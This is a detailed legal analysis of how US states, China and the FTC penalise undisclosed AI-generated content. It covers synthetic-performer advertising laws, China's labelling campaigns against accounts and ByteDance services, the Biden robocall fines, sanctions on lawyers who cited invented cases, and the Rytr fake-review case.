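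Utah's Artificial Intelligence Policy Act of 2024, which the state narrowed in 2025, requires ordinary sellers to disclose that a customer is dealing with generative AI only if the customer clearly asks. Members of licensed professions, such as therapists, must disclose it without being asked when the interaction is high-risk, for example when the system collects health data and gives personal advice. Either Utah's consumer protection division or a court can fine violators.

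Utah cannot fine a business if its system discloses, at the start of the interaction and throughout, that it is AI. This gives deployers a reason to buy chatbots with a built-in notice, although the developer owes no penalty if the notice is missing. A Utah business cannot defend against a consumer protection claim by arguing that the AI made the offending statement.

### Advertisements with synthetic performers

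The California bill became law on 16 September, according to CalMatters' *SB 1050* (2026). It requires a clear disclosure when an advertisement prominently includes a synthetic performer, meaning a realistic generated figure or voice that is not recognisable as any real person. *New York Started It. California Looks To Be Next* (2026), by the law firm Greenspoon Marder, explains that "prominently" covers a performer who demonstrates or illustrates a product in the foreground, narrates the advertisement or delivers its message. A generated passer-by in the background would not normally count.

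A breach of SB 1050 is also a breach of California's false advertising law, and therefore a misdemeanour. The Assembly committee puts the civil penalty at up to $2,500 (*SB 1050 (Ashby)*, 2026). Television stations, websites and other media that carry an advertisement need not act until a court has found that the advertisement breaks the law and they have received the order. They must then stop showing it, as far as is commercially reasonable and technically feasible.

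New York's duty covers any business "dealing in any property or service" that produces or creates an advertisement for that property or service, according to Croke Fairchild's *New York's Synthetic Performer Disclosure Law is Now in Effect* (2026). This wording creates a problem when a seller hires an agency, which makes the advertisement but does not sell the product. If ordering an advertisement does not count as producing it, both the agency and the seller could argue that the law does not apply to them. The law firm Falcon Rappaport & Berkman reads the law as placing responsibility on the advertiser and excluding media that merely carry advertisements. That reading fits the law's purpose better, but no court has yet confirmed it.

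The New York penalty could also grow quickly. Reed Smith's *Fake performer, real penalty* points out that nobody yet knows how the state will count violations. If each of 100 versions of an online advertisement counted separately, the business would owe $1,000 + 99 × $5,000 = $496,000.

Pennsylvania's law is the narrowest of the three. *Pennsylvania will require labels on misleading AI ads, with $3,000 fines* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the law applies only if the AI content creates a false impression about the goods or services, including their "nature, origin or authenticity". Pennsylvania exempts parody, text-only content and anything evidently fictional. New York requires a disclosure whether or not the advertisement misleads anyone.

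Industry groups wanted California's approach to be closer to Pennsylvania's. In TechNet's *Floor Alert* (2026), a coalition of advertising, media and technology businesses argued that SB 1050 would put labels on advertisements that deceive nobody, making people pay less attention to the labels that matter. They proposed limiting the duty to performers likely to deceive a reasonable consumer about a material claim. Their argument has some force for a generated model who silently holds a coffee cup, but little for a testimonial, which would still need a label under their proposal. The change would also require prosecutors to prove likely deception in every case, instead of just showing that the label was missing.

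The coalition also asked for 30 days to correct an advertisement before any enforcement, which would let a business avoid a penalty for an honest mistake. But many online campaigns end within 30 days, so an advertiser could deliberately leave out labels and remove the advertisement only if somebody complained.

### Can the deceived person sue?

People who lose money because of a breach of SB 1050 can sue under California's unfair competition law to get it back and to stop the practice. TechNet predicts frivolous lawsuits over the wording and placement of labels, but the Assembly committee expects public prosecutors to bring almost all the cases. The committee's prediction is more convincing for small purchases, because a successful buyer gets back only what they paid. The buyer may also have little to recover from the agency, which never received that money.

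California's SB 243 makes individual claims more worthwhile. It became law on 13 October 2025, according to LegiScan's *CA SB243* (2025), and covers companion chatbots, which offer users a continuing, human-like relationship. The company that makes the chatbot available must disclose that the chatbot is AI if a reasonable person would otherwise think it was human. Anyone injured by a breach can claim their actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater, plus legal costs. A user who lost $200 from one violation could therefore claim $1,000.

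SB 243 does not help customers of an ordinary shop, because it excludes chatbots used only for customer service, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation*. In 2026 California added another law on companion chatbots, SB 1119, which lets a child who suffers actual harm, or the child's parent, sue over a breach. WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026) reports that it was the only one of that year's California AI and privacy laws to create a new private right to sue. Lawmakers thus seem more willing to allow private claims over emotional dependence on a chatbot than over a misleading advertisement.

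### Colorado's division by fault

Colorado adopted a different method in 2026 for claims that an AI system discriminated against someone. It divides responsibility between the developer and the deployer according to their relative fault. Suppose an employer's screening tool unlawfully rejects a job applicant, who loses $100,000. If the developer is 30% at fault and the employer 70%, their shares are $30,000 and $70,000.

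This rule concerns discrimination, not disclosure. It suits cases where two companies together cause a single loss, as when an employer carelessly uses a developer's biased tool. The disclosure laws give each company its own duty and penalty, so one company's breach does not reduce what the other owes. A rule like Colorado's would be useful for disclosure only if a deceived buyer sought damages from both companies for the same loss.

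### The penalty in cases A, B and C

Suppose that the vacuum-cleaner testimonial runs in California, New York and Pennsylvania in January 2027, when all the laws in the table apply.

In case A, the generator adds no mark and the agency adds no label. The developer owes California $5,000 for each day of its breach, or $450,000 after 90 days. For one violation in each state, the agency faces up to $2,500 in California, up to $3,000 in Pennsylvania and, if New York's law covers it, $1,000 there, for a total of at most $6,500. The Pennsylvania claim is the least certain because, if the vacuum cleaner works as well as the generated woman says, the agency can argue that she created a false impression about herself and not about the product.

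In case B, the developer has added the mark and owes nothing, while the agency's position is the same as in case A.

In case C, the agency removes the mark from the finished video. California's procedure for licensees does not apply because it covers changes to the generator, not to the files it produces, so the agency pays no extra penalty under the AI Transparency Act. The removal would still help prosecutors in New York and Pennsylvania prove what the agency knew. The developer may also have to explain why the mark came off, since California requires marks that are extraordinarily difficult to remove. If the agency had instead licensed the generator and disabled its marking function, the 72-hour and 96-hour periods would apply.

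If a freelancer made the video and deceived the agency into thinking the woman was real, New York's knowledge requirement protects the agency. In Pennsylvania, the agency is liable only if it was at least reckless, for example by ignoring obvious signs that she was AI-generated. California's SB 1050 does not state a knowledge requirement, but the agency could argue that the freelancer, not the agency, created the advertisement.

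### Free speech and platform immunity

The First Amendment to the US Constitution limits the government's power to force people to speak, including by requiring labels. The leading case on AI labels is Kohls v. Bonta. In 2024, Christopher Kohls made a parody video in which a cloned voice of Kamala Harris, then a presidential candidate, called her a "diversity hire". He challenged two California laws on deceptive election content. AB 2839 restricted the distribution of such content and allowed parody only with a label, while AB 2655 required large platforms to remove or label such content.

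Judge John Mendez, of the federal district court in Sacramento, provisionally blocked most of AB 2839 in October 2024. The law required a label as large as the largest text in the video, and he found that it would have filled Kohls's whole screen and drowned out his message. In August 2025 he ruled against both laws. The Assembly committee reported in June 2026 that legal proceedings were still blocking them.

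The ruling threatens advertising labels less, because courts protect political speech more strongly than commercial speech. In Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel (1985), the Supreme Court allowed states to require purely factual and uncontroversial information in advertising if the requirement is reasonably related to preventing deception and not unduly burdensome. A short statement that a performer is synthetic seems to fit that description. But in NIFLA v. Becerra (2018), the court struck down a California notice requirement partly because the state had shown only a hypothetical harm.

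The industry's complaint about advertisements that deceive nobody may therefore also be a constitutional argument. Pennsylvania's law is the easiest to defend because it applies only where there is a false impression. New York and California can defend requiring a label on a fake customer, but would find it harder to justify requiring one on an AI-generated model who makes no claim about the product. No major lawsuit had challenged New York's law by August 2026, according to Falcon Rappaport & Berkman.

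A challenger could argue that California's machine-readable mark regulates protected speech, because it goes into parody and political videos as well as advertisements. But the main defect of the label in Kohls's case was that it covered the screen or interrupted the message, and the mark does neither.

Platforms have a separate defence in Section 230, a 1996 federal law that generally prevents courts from treating an online service as the publisher of what other people post. Judge Mendez ruled against AB 2655 on this ground. The agency cannot use the defence for its own advertisement. A developer would struggle to use it against the duty to mark, because that duty concerns how its own product works.

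SB 1050 reduces the conflict with Section 230 by exempting media until a court has ruled against the advertisement, but the conflict may remain for websites. In Hassell v. Bird (2018), California's Supreme Court held that Section 230 protected the review site Yelp from an order to remove reviews that a lower court had found defamatory.

### Could federal law override the state laws?

Congress can preempt, or override, state laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation from a budget bill. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order that told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and his advisers to draft legislation overriding many of them. An executive order cannot repeal a state law by itself, so the states' penalties remain enforceable unless Congress overrides them or a court blocks them.

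The states have continued to legislate. In April 2026 a committee of Pennsylvania's House of Representatives advanced a resolution urging Congress and the White House to stop trying to impose a moratorium for now, according to the Pennsylvania House Democrats. California completed its new laws at the end of September. At the same time, executives of leading AI companies met Trump in Washington and endorsed a federal approach that WilmerHale describes as favouring self-regulation over government oversight. Congress had not overridden the state disclosure laws by then.

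A federal override would probably threaten developers' duties more than deployers'. The case for one national rule is strongest for a company that supplies the same generator in all 50 states and would otherwise have to meet several marking standards. States have long policed deceptive advertising, and an advertiser that already adapts its campaigns to different states can add a label where one is required.

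## Who has been punished so far?

Most of the known penalties for undisclosed AI content have gone to people who posted it, and most of those people were in China. China's internet regulator has also acted against a developer, ByteDance, but has not announced a fine. In the United States, a political consultant and a telephone company faced penalties over an AI imitation of President Biden's voice, and courts have sanctioned lawyers over AI-written filings, mostly under rules unrelated to AI disclosure. Elsewhere there have been few penalties because the laws are new, and fines under Article 50 of the EU's AI Act were still to come in August 2026. The US Federal Trade Commission and Italian authorities have relied on consumer-protection law instead.

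### What China's labelling measures require

China's *Measures for Labeling of AI-Generated Synthetic Content* (2025, translation in AGORA) took effect on 1 September 2025 and give duties to generation services, platforms and ordinary users. A company that runs a generator must put a machine-readable mark (an "implicit label") in each file's metadata, with the company's name or code and a reference number for the content. The measures encourage watermarks but do not require them. For the types of generator listed in China's earlier rules on synthetic media, the company must also add a visible label (an "explicit label"), which has to stay in the file when a user downloads it. In the EU, the deployer would have to add the visible label.

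A user can ask for a file without the visible label, but not without the machine-readable mark. The service may agree if its user agreement makes clear that the user is responsible for labelling. It must then keep the relevant logs for at least six months, which would help an authority find out who asked for the file. An advertising agency could use this option to add a label in its own style.

Platforms must check what people post and add a notice that depends on what they find:

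- If the metadata contains a mark, the notice says that the content is AI-generated.
- If there is no mark but the user declares AI use, it says that the content may be AI-generated.
- If there is neither, but the platform detects a visible label or other traces of AI, it says that the content is suspected of being AI-generated.

In all three situations, the platform also adds its own name or code to the metadata. App stores must ask whether a new app offers generative AI and, if it does, check its labelling documents.

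China's measures require users to declare AI content when they post it and to label it with the platform's tool. Private individuals are not exempt, so someone who posts a realistic fake of a politician for fun must label it in China but not under the EU AI Act. Article 10 also forbids anyone to maliciously delete, alter, forge or hide a label, or to supply tools for doing so. EU law has no equivalent ban on removing marks on purpose. The word "maliciously" probably protects a user whose editing software drops the metadata without their knowledge.

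If the vacuum-cleaner testimonial appeared on a Chinese platform, more companies could be in breach than in Europe. In case A, the generator's operator has left out the mark and the agency has failed to declare AI use. In case B, the agency added no label but the mark is present, so the platform breaches its own duty if it doesn't read the mark and warn viewers. In case C, the agency has removed the mark, which is banned, and failed to declare AI use. The platform can then warn viewers only if it finds other traces of AI.

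China's measures set no fines. Article 13 leaves penalties to existing laws and to the regulators for the internet, telecommunications, policing and broadcasting. China therefore has no single maximum fine to compare with the EU's €15 million, and most sanctions so far have not been fines.

### Penalties for accounts, apps and ByteDance

The Cyberspace Administration of China, the national internet regulator, announced penalties for apps less than three months after the measures took effect. On 25 November 2025 it reported warnings, correction orders and removals from app stores, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration of China imposed warnings, rectification orders and app-store removals*. An app removed from the stores cannot easily gain new users, so removal may cost a small integrator more than a moderate fine.

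The regulator turned to users in February 2026. TechNode reported penalties against 13,421 accounts and the removal of more than 543,000 items. In *China cracks down on unlabeled AI content on Weibo, Douyin*, Li (2026) wrote that the accounts were on platforms including Weibo, Douyin, Kuaishou, Bilibili and WeChat, and called the action the first major enforcement disclosed under the labelling rules. Li describes the accounts as removed, while TechNode mentions only penalties, so some owners may have received a lighter sanction.

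The platforms carried out these penalties on the regulator's orders, and some added their own. On 13 February the social network Xiaohongshu announced that it would limit the reach of AI content that users had not labelled. Dou (2026) reported in *Xiaohongshu to Limit Reach of Unlabeled AI Posts After Seedance 2.0 Backlash* that the policy followed complaints about realistic videos impersonating public figures, after a controversy over clips made with a new ByteDance model. Xiaohongshu had no power over the model, but it could restrict the people who posted its output.

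A later action affected far more accounts. OECD's *China Removes 98,000 Accounts for Unlabeled AI-Generated Content*, a machine-written entry in a database of AI incidents, records that China removed over 98,000 social media accounts for posting AI-generated videos and other content without proper labels.

On 28 April 2026 the regulator announced penalties for three ByteDance services, the video editor Jianying, the app Maoxiang and the website Jimeng AI. According to Reuters, it found that they had not effectively implemented the required labelling. TechNode, which calls two of the services CapCut and Dreamina AI, reported that they breached the Cybersecurity Law and China's rules on generative AI as well as the labelling measures. According to Xinhua's *Chinese internet platforms punished for AI-generated content labeling violations* (2026), the sanctions were regulatory inquiries, correction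 orders and warnings, and the authorities also penalised the individuals responsible.

ByteDance develops its own models, so this case comes closest to punishing a developer for missing labels. But Reuters notes that the regulator gave no details of the penalties, so it is unclear whether anyone paid money. No authority appears to have fined a developer specifically for leaving out an AI label or mark. The penalties for individuals are also unusual; the EU AI Act would fine only the company in such a case. Personal penalties give Chinese managers their own reason to make sure the labels work.

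Later Chinese campaigns are harder to count as disclosure cases. In June 2026 the authorities penalised accounts for spreading false military information made with AI (Jiang, 2026, *China cracks down on AI-generated false military information*). In July short-video platforms acted against missing content labels (Digital Policy Alert, *Cyberspace Administration confirmed short video platforms took measures*), but under a May policy that seems to cover more than AI. OECD's *China Cracks Down on Harmful AI-Generated Content* (2026) records removals or penalties for 49,000 accounts, 2,400 apps and over 5.6 million posts. That campaign covered misinformation, violent material, impersonation and content that endangered children, whether or not the posts had labels.

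### What the Chinese figures can show

The authorities have penalised three ByteDance services and, in the two labelling campaigns, more than 110,000 accounts. There are far more users than developers to punish, so these totals do not show that the authorities are much stricter with users. Xinhua puts the number of generative AI users in China at 602 million. If every penalised account belonged to a different person, the campaigns penalised less than 0.02% of users. Three services would be a larger share, 0.03%, even if China had 10,000 generation services.

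The figures also combine missing labels with worse behaviour. According to TechNode, the violations in February included fabricated stories, impersonation of public figures and malicious reports of incidents that never happened. Someone who invents a disaster would probably be penalised in China even if they labelled the video. The totals do not separate these accounts from those of people who forgot to label a harmless AI clip, so they cannot show how often the authorities punish a missing label by itself.

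A count of penalties is a poor measure of their effect, because the sanctions also differ in kind. Losing an account can end a small creator's income, while ByteDance can withstand a warning. A correction order can help viewers more than thousands of account closures, because it changes everything the generator produces afterwards. Xinhua reports that people in China made more than 2 billion AI audio and video clips in 2025. The three ByteDance services' share of these is unknown, but if it were only 1%, or 20 million clips, fixing their labels would affect about 37 times as many items as the February campaign removed.

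### The robocalls that imitated President Biden

In the best-documented American case, thousands of voters received a recorded call two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary in January 2024. The voice sounded like President Biden's and urged them to "save" their vote for November. Steve Kramer, a political consultant, had written the script and paid a magician in New Orleans $150 to make the recording. The magician used software from ElevenLabs, a developer of voice generators, according to the *Forfeiture Order* (2024) from the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates telephone services in the United States.

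The FCC fined Kramer $6 million under the Truth in Caller ID Act. This law forbids callers to display a misleading number with intent to defraud or cause harm. Kramer had chosen a number belonging to the family of a prominent local Democrat, who was running a campaign to get people to vote for Biden. Of the 9,581 calls, the FCC verified 3,000 and calculated the fine from those:

- Base amount: 3,000 × $1,000 = $3 million.
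- Increase of 100% for the seriousness of the violations: $3 million × 2 = $6 million.

The FCC fined Kramer for displaying a false number, not for failing to disclose AI use. It states that a caller-ID violation is "not dependent on the content of the call", although a cloned voice can be further evidence that the caller meant to deceive. The law firm Cooley (2024) also notes that neither of the two fines the FCC proposed in this case was based on the AI voice. The FCC could not have fined Kramer on this ground if he had displayed his own number, even though voters would have heard the same imitation of the president. He might still have broken the law if he had announced that the voice was artificial but kept the false number.

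The other fine concerned Lingo Telecom, which put many of the calls on the telephone network. US telephone companies must sign calls electronically to indicate how much they know about the caller. The highest rating, A, means that the company knows its customer and has verified the customer's right to use the number. Lingo gave this rating to 3,978 of the calls because its customer, Life Corporation, had certified that it checked such numbers itself. Lingo did not check whether Life's clients could use the number. The FCC proposed a fine of $2 million and settled for $1 million, according to its *Order* (2024).

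The signature is a little like a machine-readable mark, since other companies rely on it to judge whether a call is what it appears to be. Lingo's case suggests that a regulator can penalise a company for a false technical signal even if somebody else planned the deception. Under the settlement, Lingo can give the top rating only to numbers it supplied to the caller itself, and can no longer rely on a customer's promise alone.

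Three voters and the League of Women Voters, a civic organisation, also sued Kramer and the companies that delivered the calls. This table shows what happened to each participant.

| Participant | Part in the calls | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Steve Kramer | Wrote the script and ordered the calls | $6 million fine; $22,500 in damages; acquittal on criminal charges |
| The magician | Made the recording | No FCC fine; not a defendant in the voters' lawsuit |
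| ElevenLabs | Supplied the voice generator | No FCC fine; not a defendant in the voters' lawsuit |
| Voice Broadcasting and Life Corporation | Placed the calls | Settlement with the voters and the League |
| Lingo Telecom | Put calls on the network and signed them | $1 million settlement with the FCC; separate settlement with the voters and the League |

ElevenLabs received no penalty. It suspended the account of the user who made the recording after the security company Pindrop traced the audio to ElevenLabs software, according to an unnamed source quoted by Fortune (2024). The suspension came after the calls, though it may have prevented another fake from that account.

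The damages were $7,500 for each voter. The US District Court for the District of New Hampshire's *Report and Recommendation* (2025) adds $500 under a federal law on automated calls to $2,000 under two New Hampshire election laws, then triples the total because Kramer acted knowingly. One of the state laws requires recorded political messages to identify who sent them and who paid. Kramer therefore broke a disclosure rule, but it concerned the message's sponsor, not the use of AI.

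All three voters realised that the caller was not Biden, and they all voted. They could still recover money because these laws set a fixed sum for each violation. They did not have to prove a loss, which the buyer of the vacuum cleaner usually would. The drawback is that people can collect these sums even if the message did not deceive them.

In the criminal case, a jury acquitted Kramer in June 2025 of 11 charges of voter suppression and 11 of impersonating a candidate. The defence argued that the primary was only a straw poll and that the message never gave Biden's name (Ramer, 2025, *New Hampshire jury acquits consultant behind AI robocalls mimicking Biden*). Kramer did not appear in the civil case, so the judge ruled against him by default. He said he would pay neither the damages nor the FCC's fine (Insurance Journal, 2025). The person most responsible for the deception therefore refused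 to pay the largest fine, while a telephone company that had not made the recording agreed to pay $1 million.

### Lawyers who relied on AI

Lawyers are another large group of AI users whom courts can easily punish. Generative AI sometimes invents court decisions, and lawyers who do not check its output may cite them. Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist, keeps a public list of court decisions that deal with such inventions. It contained 2,184 cases on 10 October 2026, 1,492 of them in the United States, according to the software vendor Vaquill (2026). An earlier count from Charlotin that year was 1,352.

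Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* lists decisions in which a court found or implied that a party had relied on invented material, along with a few in which AI use was only alleged. It is not a count of lawyers punished for hiding AI use, because a decision can appear on it even if the court imposed no sanction, and a lawyer who secretly used AI to write an accurate filing would not normally appear.

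Recent sanctions vary widely in size and purpose:

- In New York, a federal judge ordered a lawyer to pay nearly $39,000 to the lawyers who had uncovered his false citations, according to Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K*. The judge had already imposed sanctions that ended the case, which can harm the client as well as the lawyer.
- In Canada, a lawyer who had used fabricated citations had to pay $31,150 towards the costs of the Law Society of Ontario, the profession's regulator. An expert quoted in Law Times' *Lawyer who used AI-fabricated citations hit with $31,150 in costs to LSO* (2026) called it the highest such figure from any Canadian court or tribunal.
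- In New Mexico, the state's highest court fined a lawyer after ChatGPT invented police testimony in a murder appeal, according to The Jerusalem Post's *New Mexico court fines lawyer for ChatGPT use in murder conviction appeal*.

A federal magistrate judge in Delaware found that three lawyers had broken professional rules by filing a brief with false AI citations, but imposed $3,000 sanctions on only two of them. The third, a local lawyer, had received the brief at the last minute and took responsibility for its errors anyway, according to Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared*. A regulator could likewise hold an advertiser responsible but spare it a fine because it had little time to check, for example if its agency delivered a finished testimonial an hour before publication.

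In all four cases, the lawyer's main fault was presenting something false to a court. Telling the judge about ChatGPT would not have made the citations real. Failing to disclose AI use is a separate wrong, which a lawyer can commit only where a court order or another rule requires disclosure. Some US judges have issued such orders. A lawyer who ignores one can be sanctioned even if every citation is correct, but Charlotin's figures do not show how often this happens. Such sanctions are probably rarer than those for false citations, because anyone can check whether a cited case exists, while an accurate AI-written paragraph may leave no sign that the lawyer used AI.

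California will make both duties state law in 2027. SB 574 forbids attorneys from handing their legal work over to generative AI. They must verify what it produces, tell the court when they used it for a filing and keep clients' information confidential (Maxwell, 2026, *New California Laws Taking Effect In 2027 Target AI, Social Media, ICE*). An attorney will be able to break either duty while meeting the other, by disclosing AI use but filing an invented case, or by filing an accurate brief but hiding the AI use. The duties apply to the attorney who uses the tool, not the company that developed it.

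### Who is easiest to reach?

The people and companies that authorities reached most easily had something to lose besides money. Chinese users could lose their accounts, apps their place in the stores, and lawyers their licence and the trust of judges. A telephone company depends on other companies accepting its calls. In February 2024 the FCC gave Lingo 48 hours to deal effectively with illegal calls and announced that other companies could block all of its traffic if it failed. Lingo settled in August. Kramer had no comparable FCC licence to lose, so the agency was left trying to collect a debt from him.

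Investigators also used records to trace the calls from Lingo to Life Corporation, then to Voice Broadcasting and its client, although Kramer had told the magician that nobody could trace them. The logs that Chinese services must keep could similarly help trace a user who asks for an unlabelled file. They are less useful if the user gave a false name or the service deleted them before a complaint arrived.

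Neither the EU AI Act nor California's AI Transparency Act required ElevenLabs to mark its recordings in January 2024, because their marking rules did not apply yet. The EU's grace period for older generators ended only on 2 December 2026. The lack of fines therefore does not show that developers are hard to reach. The ByteDance case suggests that a regulator can act quickly against a large domestic developer once a duty exists. Whether a European or Californian authority could do the same to a small developer abroad is still untested.

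The agency behind the vacuum-cleaner testimonial would probably be easier to punish than Kramer because it has a business and an advertising account to protect. A freelancer who sells fake testimonials under changing names has much less to lose. Closing one account would do little if the freelancer could open another the next day.

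## Can consumer-protection law punish hidden AI use?

Consumer-protection law can punish hidden AI use if hiding it was likely to mislead consumers about something that affects what they buy. The United States, the EU and the United Kingdom all ban deceptive business practices in general terms, so an authority can act even where no law requires an AI label. It can also act against companies that the disclosure laws do not cover, such as a vacuum-cleaner seller that only commissioned an AI-generated testimonial. A missing label is not enough by itself, because the authority usually has to show that the missing information mattered to buyers. The authority can rarely punish the developer of the generator.

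### How US law defines deception

Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act bans "unfair or deceptive acts or practices" in commerce. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces it, and a deceived buyer cannot sue under it. In a policy statement sent to Congress, the FTC (1983) set out three elements of deception:

1. A representation, omission or practice is likely to mislead.
2. It is likely to mislead consumers who act reasonably in the circumstances.
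3. It is material, meaning that it is likely to affect consumers' choices or conduct regarding a product.

The FTC does not have to find anyone who believed the advertisement. In case B, where the generator adds its mark but the agency adds no visible label, the first element is partly easy to establish because the woman falsely says she has used the vacuum cleaner for a year. The FTC judges an advertisement by its overall impression, and even a printed disclaimer may not correct a misleading impression if few people read it.

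The missing label is a harder case. The FTC treats an omission as deceptive only if it leaves uncorrected a false belief that the advertisement or the sale itself created. It is not enough that consumers would benefit from the information. In a 1976 case, a business sold unmarked craft goods in Alaska, and the FTC's lawyers argued that buyers would assume Alaska Natives had made them by hand. The FTC dismissed the complaint because nobody had produced evidence that buyers assumed this.

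People who see a realistic woman on a screen are more likely to assume she is real than people who see an unmarked carving are to assume a particular person carved it. But viewers will make that assumption less readily as they get used to generated actors. If most people come to expect them in advertisements, failing to disclose AI use will mislead fewer viewers, and the FTC will need better evidence that it misleads anyone.

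Under the second element, a practice can be deceptive if it misleads a significant minority of reasonable consumers, even if it would not mislead the average viewer. If the advertisement targets older people, the FTC asks how a reasonable older person would understand it.

### Why materiality is the hard element

The FTC presumes that express claims and information about a product's safety, cost or central characteristics are material. It presumes the same of omitted information if the seller knew, or should have known, that an ordinary consumer would need it to evaluate the product. The woman's claim of a year's use is express, and it concerns the vacuum cleaner's durability. The advertising agency would have to rebut the presumption, which would be difficult.

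However, a penalty on that claim would be for the false experience, not the hidden AI use. Suppose instead that the generated woman says only, and truthfully, that the vacuum cleaner weighs three kilograms and costs €200. Viewers still take her for a real person, but they would learn nothing about the product by knowing she was generated.

None of the presumptions clearly applies to this version, so the FTC would probably need evidence. It accepts reliable surveys, credible testimony, or proof that products with the advertised feature cost more than comparable ones without it. For a survey, researchers could show the advertisement to two similar groups, adding an AI label for only one. The omission would hardly matter if 30% of viewers would buy without the label and 29% with it, but it would clearly be material if the label reduced the figure to 15%.

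The FTC takes consumers' preferences as given, so if buyers dislike AI-generated people, the agency does not have to show that the dislike is sensible.

The agency's position is worse in case C, where it removes the mark. The FTC infers materiality when evidence shows that a seller intended to make an implied claim. An email telling an editor to remove the mark "so that she passes for a customer" would be evidence of that intent.

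Materiality is also easier to prove when the AI output is the product. Suppose a website sells portraits "by our artists" for $200 and delivers generated images that cost $20 elsewhere. Who made the portrait is a central characteristic of the product, and the price difference is evidence that customers care about it.

In another policy statement, the FTC (2016) applies its test to advertisements disguised as other content, such as news articles. This supports the view that concealing a source can be deceptive, but the parallel with hidden AI use is imperfect. A reader who mistakes an advertisement for independent journalism gives its claims too much weight. A viewer of an ordinary commercial already knows that a seller paid for it, so learning that the presenter is artificial may change the viewer's judgment of its claims much less.

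### The rule on fake reviews

In August 2024, the FTC adopted a more specific rule on fake reviews and testimonials, which covers AI-generated ones, as MediaPost's *AI Company Rytr Enabled Users To Create Fake Reviews, FTC Charges* noted. The rule prohibits businesses from creating or selling a testimonial that materially misrepresents that the speaker exists or has used the product. The vacuum-cleaner advertisement makes both misrepresentations.

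A seller also breaks the rule if it spreads a testimonial about its own product that it knew or should have known was false. A vacuum-cleaner company could therefore be liable for a fake testimonial if it never asked where its agency found the customer, whereas the AI Act gives the company a reason not to ask.

The rule matters most because it lets the FTC seek civil penalties. For a first breach of Section 5 alone, the FTC can generally order a company to stop but cannot obtain a civil penalty. For a breach of the rule, it can ask a court for more than $50,000 per violation if the company knew, or should have known, that it was breaking the rule. The court can also order refunds.

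But the rule does not impose a general duty to disclose AI. An AI presenter can list the product's features without a label and not break the rule, provided it doesn't pose as a customer. A presenter that claims to have used the product for a year might break the rule even if it is labelled as AI.

### Rytr and the means of deception

Section 5 can also apply to a company that never speaks to consumers. In 1922 the US Supreme Court held Winsted Hosiery liable for giving shops the means to deceive their customers. The company had sold the shops clothing with false labels about its wool content, which the shops knew were false but their customers did not. Lawyers call this "means and instrumentalities" liability, and it is the most obvious way to hold an AI developer liable under Section 5.

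The FTC tried to apply consumer-protection law to Rytr, a company with an AI writing assistant. The assistant offered 43 types of text, including "Testimonial & Review". According to the FTC's *Complaint*, a user who entered little more than "this product" and "dog shampoo" received a review written as if by a delighted dog owner whose pet now shed less hair. The user had supplied none of those details.

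An unlimited subscription to the tool cost $29 a month, and some customers generated so many reviews that the volume is hard to explain by legitimate use. The FTC found that 24 subscribers had each generated more than 10,000. One generated over 83,000 for packing and moving services, and another generated more than 39,200 in one month for "replica" designer handbags and watches.

On 25 September 2024 the FTC published its complaint against Rytr and a proposed settlement. It accused the company of supplying the means of deception and, separately, of an unfair practice. On 16 December it approved the final order by three votes to two. The order imposed no fine but banned Rytr from selling any service dedicated to generating reviews or testimonials.

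Two commissioners dissented. Ferguson (2024), in *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, argued that the theory would also condemn the makers of pencils, printers and word processors, since anyone could use them to write a false review. He accepted that a supplier can be liable for a product with lawful uses, but only if the supplier knows, or has reason to know, that the customer will use it to deceive. His example was a watch company that licensed its trademark for use on clocks. A court held the company liable because it knew the licensee was misleading buyers about who had made the clocks and did nothing.

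Ferguson also pointed out that earlier in 2024 the FTC had dropped a similar provision from its rule against impersonating businesses and government agencies, after commenters warned that it would impose strict liability on unwitting suppliers. The FTC then proposed a version that required knowledge.

The other dissent focused on the evidence. Holyoak (2024), in *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Melissa Holyoak*, objected that the FTC had not shown that anyone had posted even one Rytr review. She saw the tool as a drafting aid. For example, a dog owner who read the generated line about shedding might remember that the shedding had worsened and write a more useful review. The law firm Kelley Drye made a similar point about the absence of deception in *Amidst AI Crackdown Hype, FTC Stakes Out Aggressive New Position on Unfairness*.

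Consumer Reports (2024), a consumer organisation, supported the settlement. It argued that weak enforcement, especially against the intermediaries that help spread fake reviews, had allowed misinformation to distort markets. It was disappointed that neither dissent addressed the harm fake reviews do.

In December 2025 the FTC set the order aside by two votes to none, with Ferguson now its chairman. Rytr agreed to this. The FTC's *Order Reopening and Setting Aside Order* gives two connected reasons: the complaint had not described a breach of Section 5, and the ban therefore burdened AI innovation without protecting anyone. President Trump's AI Action Plan had told the agency to review its past orders for such burdens. The FTC recognised at least three situations in which a supplier can still be liable:

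- It gives sellers deceptive marketing material, which they pass on to consumers.
- Its product is inherently deceptive.
- It knows, or has reason to know, that its customer will use the product to break Section 5.

Ferguson's requirement of knowledge is sensible, because a supplier of a general-purpose tool cannot check everything that customers write. But the comparison with pencils understates the evidence against Rytr. A pencil manufacturer has no record of what its customers write, whereas Rytr had records of one subscriber producing tens of thousands of reviews for replica goods. The case failed because the FTC did not connect the tool to any actual deception. It might have met even Ferguson's standard if the FTC had traced some of those reviews to shopping websites and shown that Rytr had noticed the volume.

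In another case from the same months, the company was more directly connected to the deception. Sitejabber, a review platform that uses AI, collected ratings from shoppers at the time of purchase, before they had received anything. According to the FTC's *Sitejabber; Analysis of Proposed Consent Order To Aid Public Comment* (2024), it presented these as ratings from people with experience of the products and gave its clients widgets to show them on their own websites. All five commissioners supported the complaint, including the claim that Sitejabber had supplied the means of deception. Unlike Rytr, which had only supplied drafts, Sitejabber had made misleading claims itself. Greenberg Traurig's *FTC Takes a Jab at AI-Enabled Sitejabber for Deceptive Consumer Reviews* (2024) reports that Ferguson considered the two companies' conduct very different.

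The developer of the video generator is closer to Rytr than to Sitejabber. Its product has many honest uses, and the agency decided to present the woman as a customer. The developer's risk would increase if it kept the agency's account open after complaints showed that the agency was publishing fake testimonials. Omitting the machine-readable mark, as in case A, would add little to a deception claim, since the viewer would never have read the mark. But a developer that promised its customers a durable watermark and supplied none would have made a false claim about its own product.

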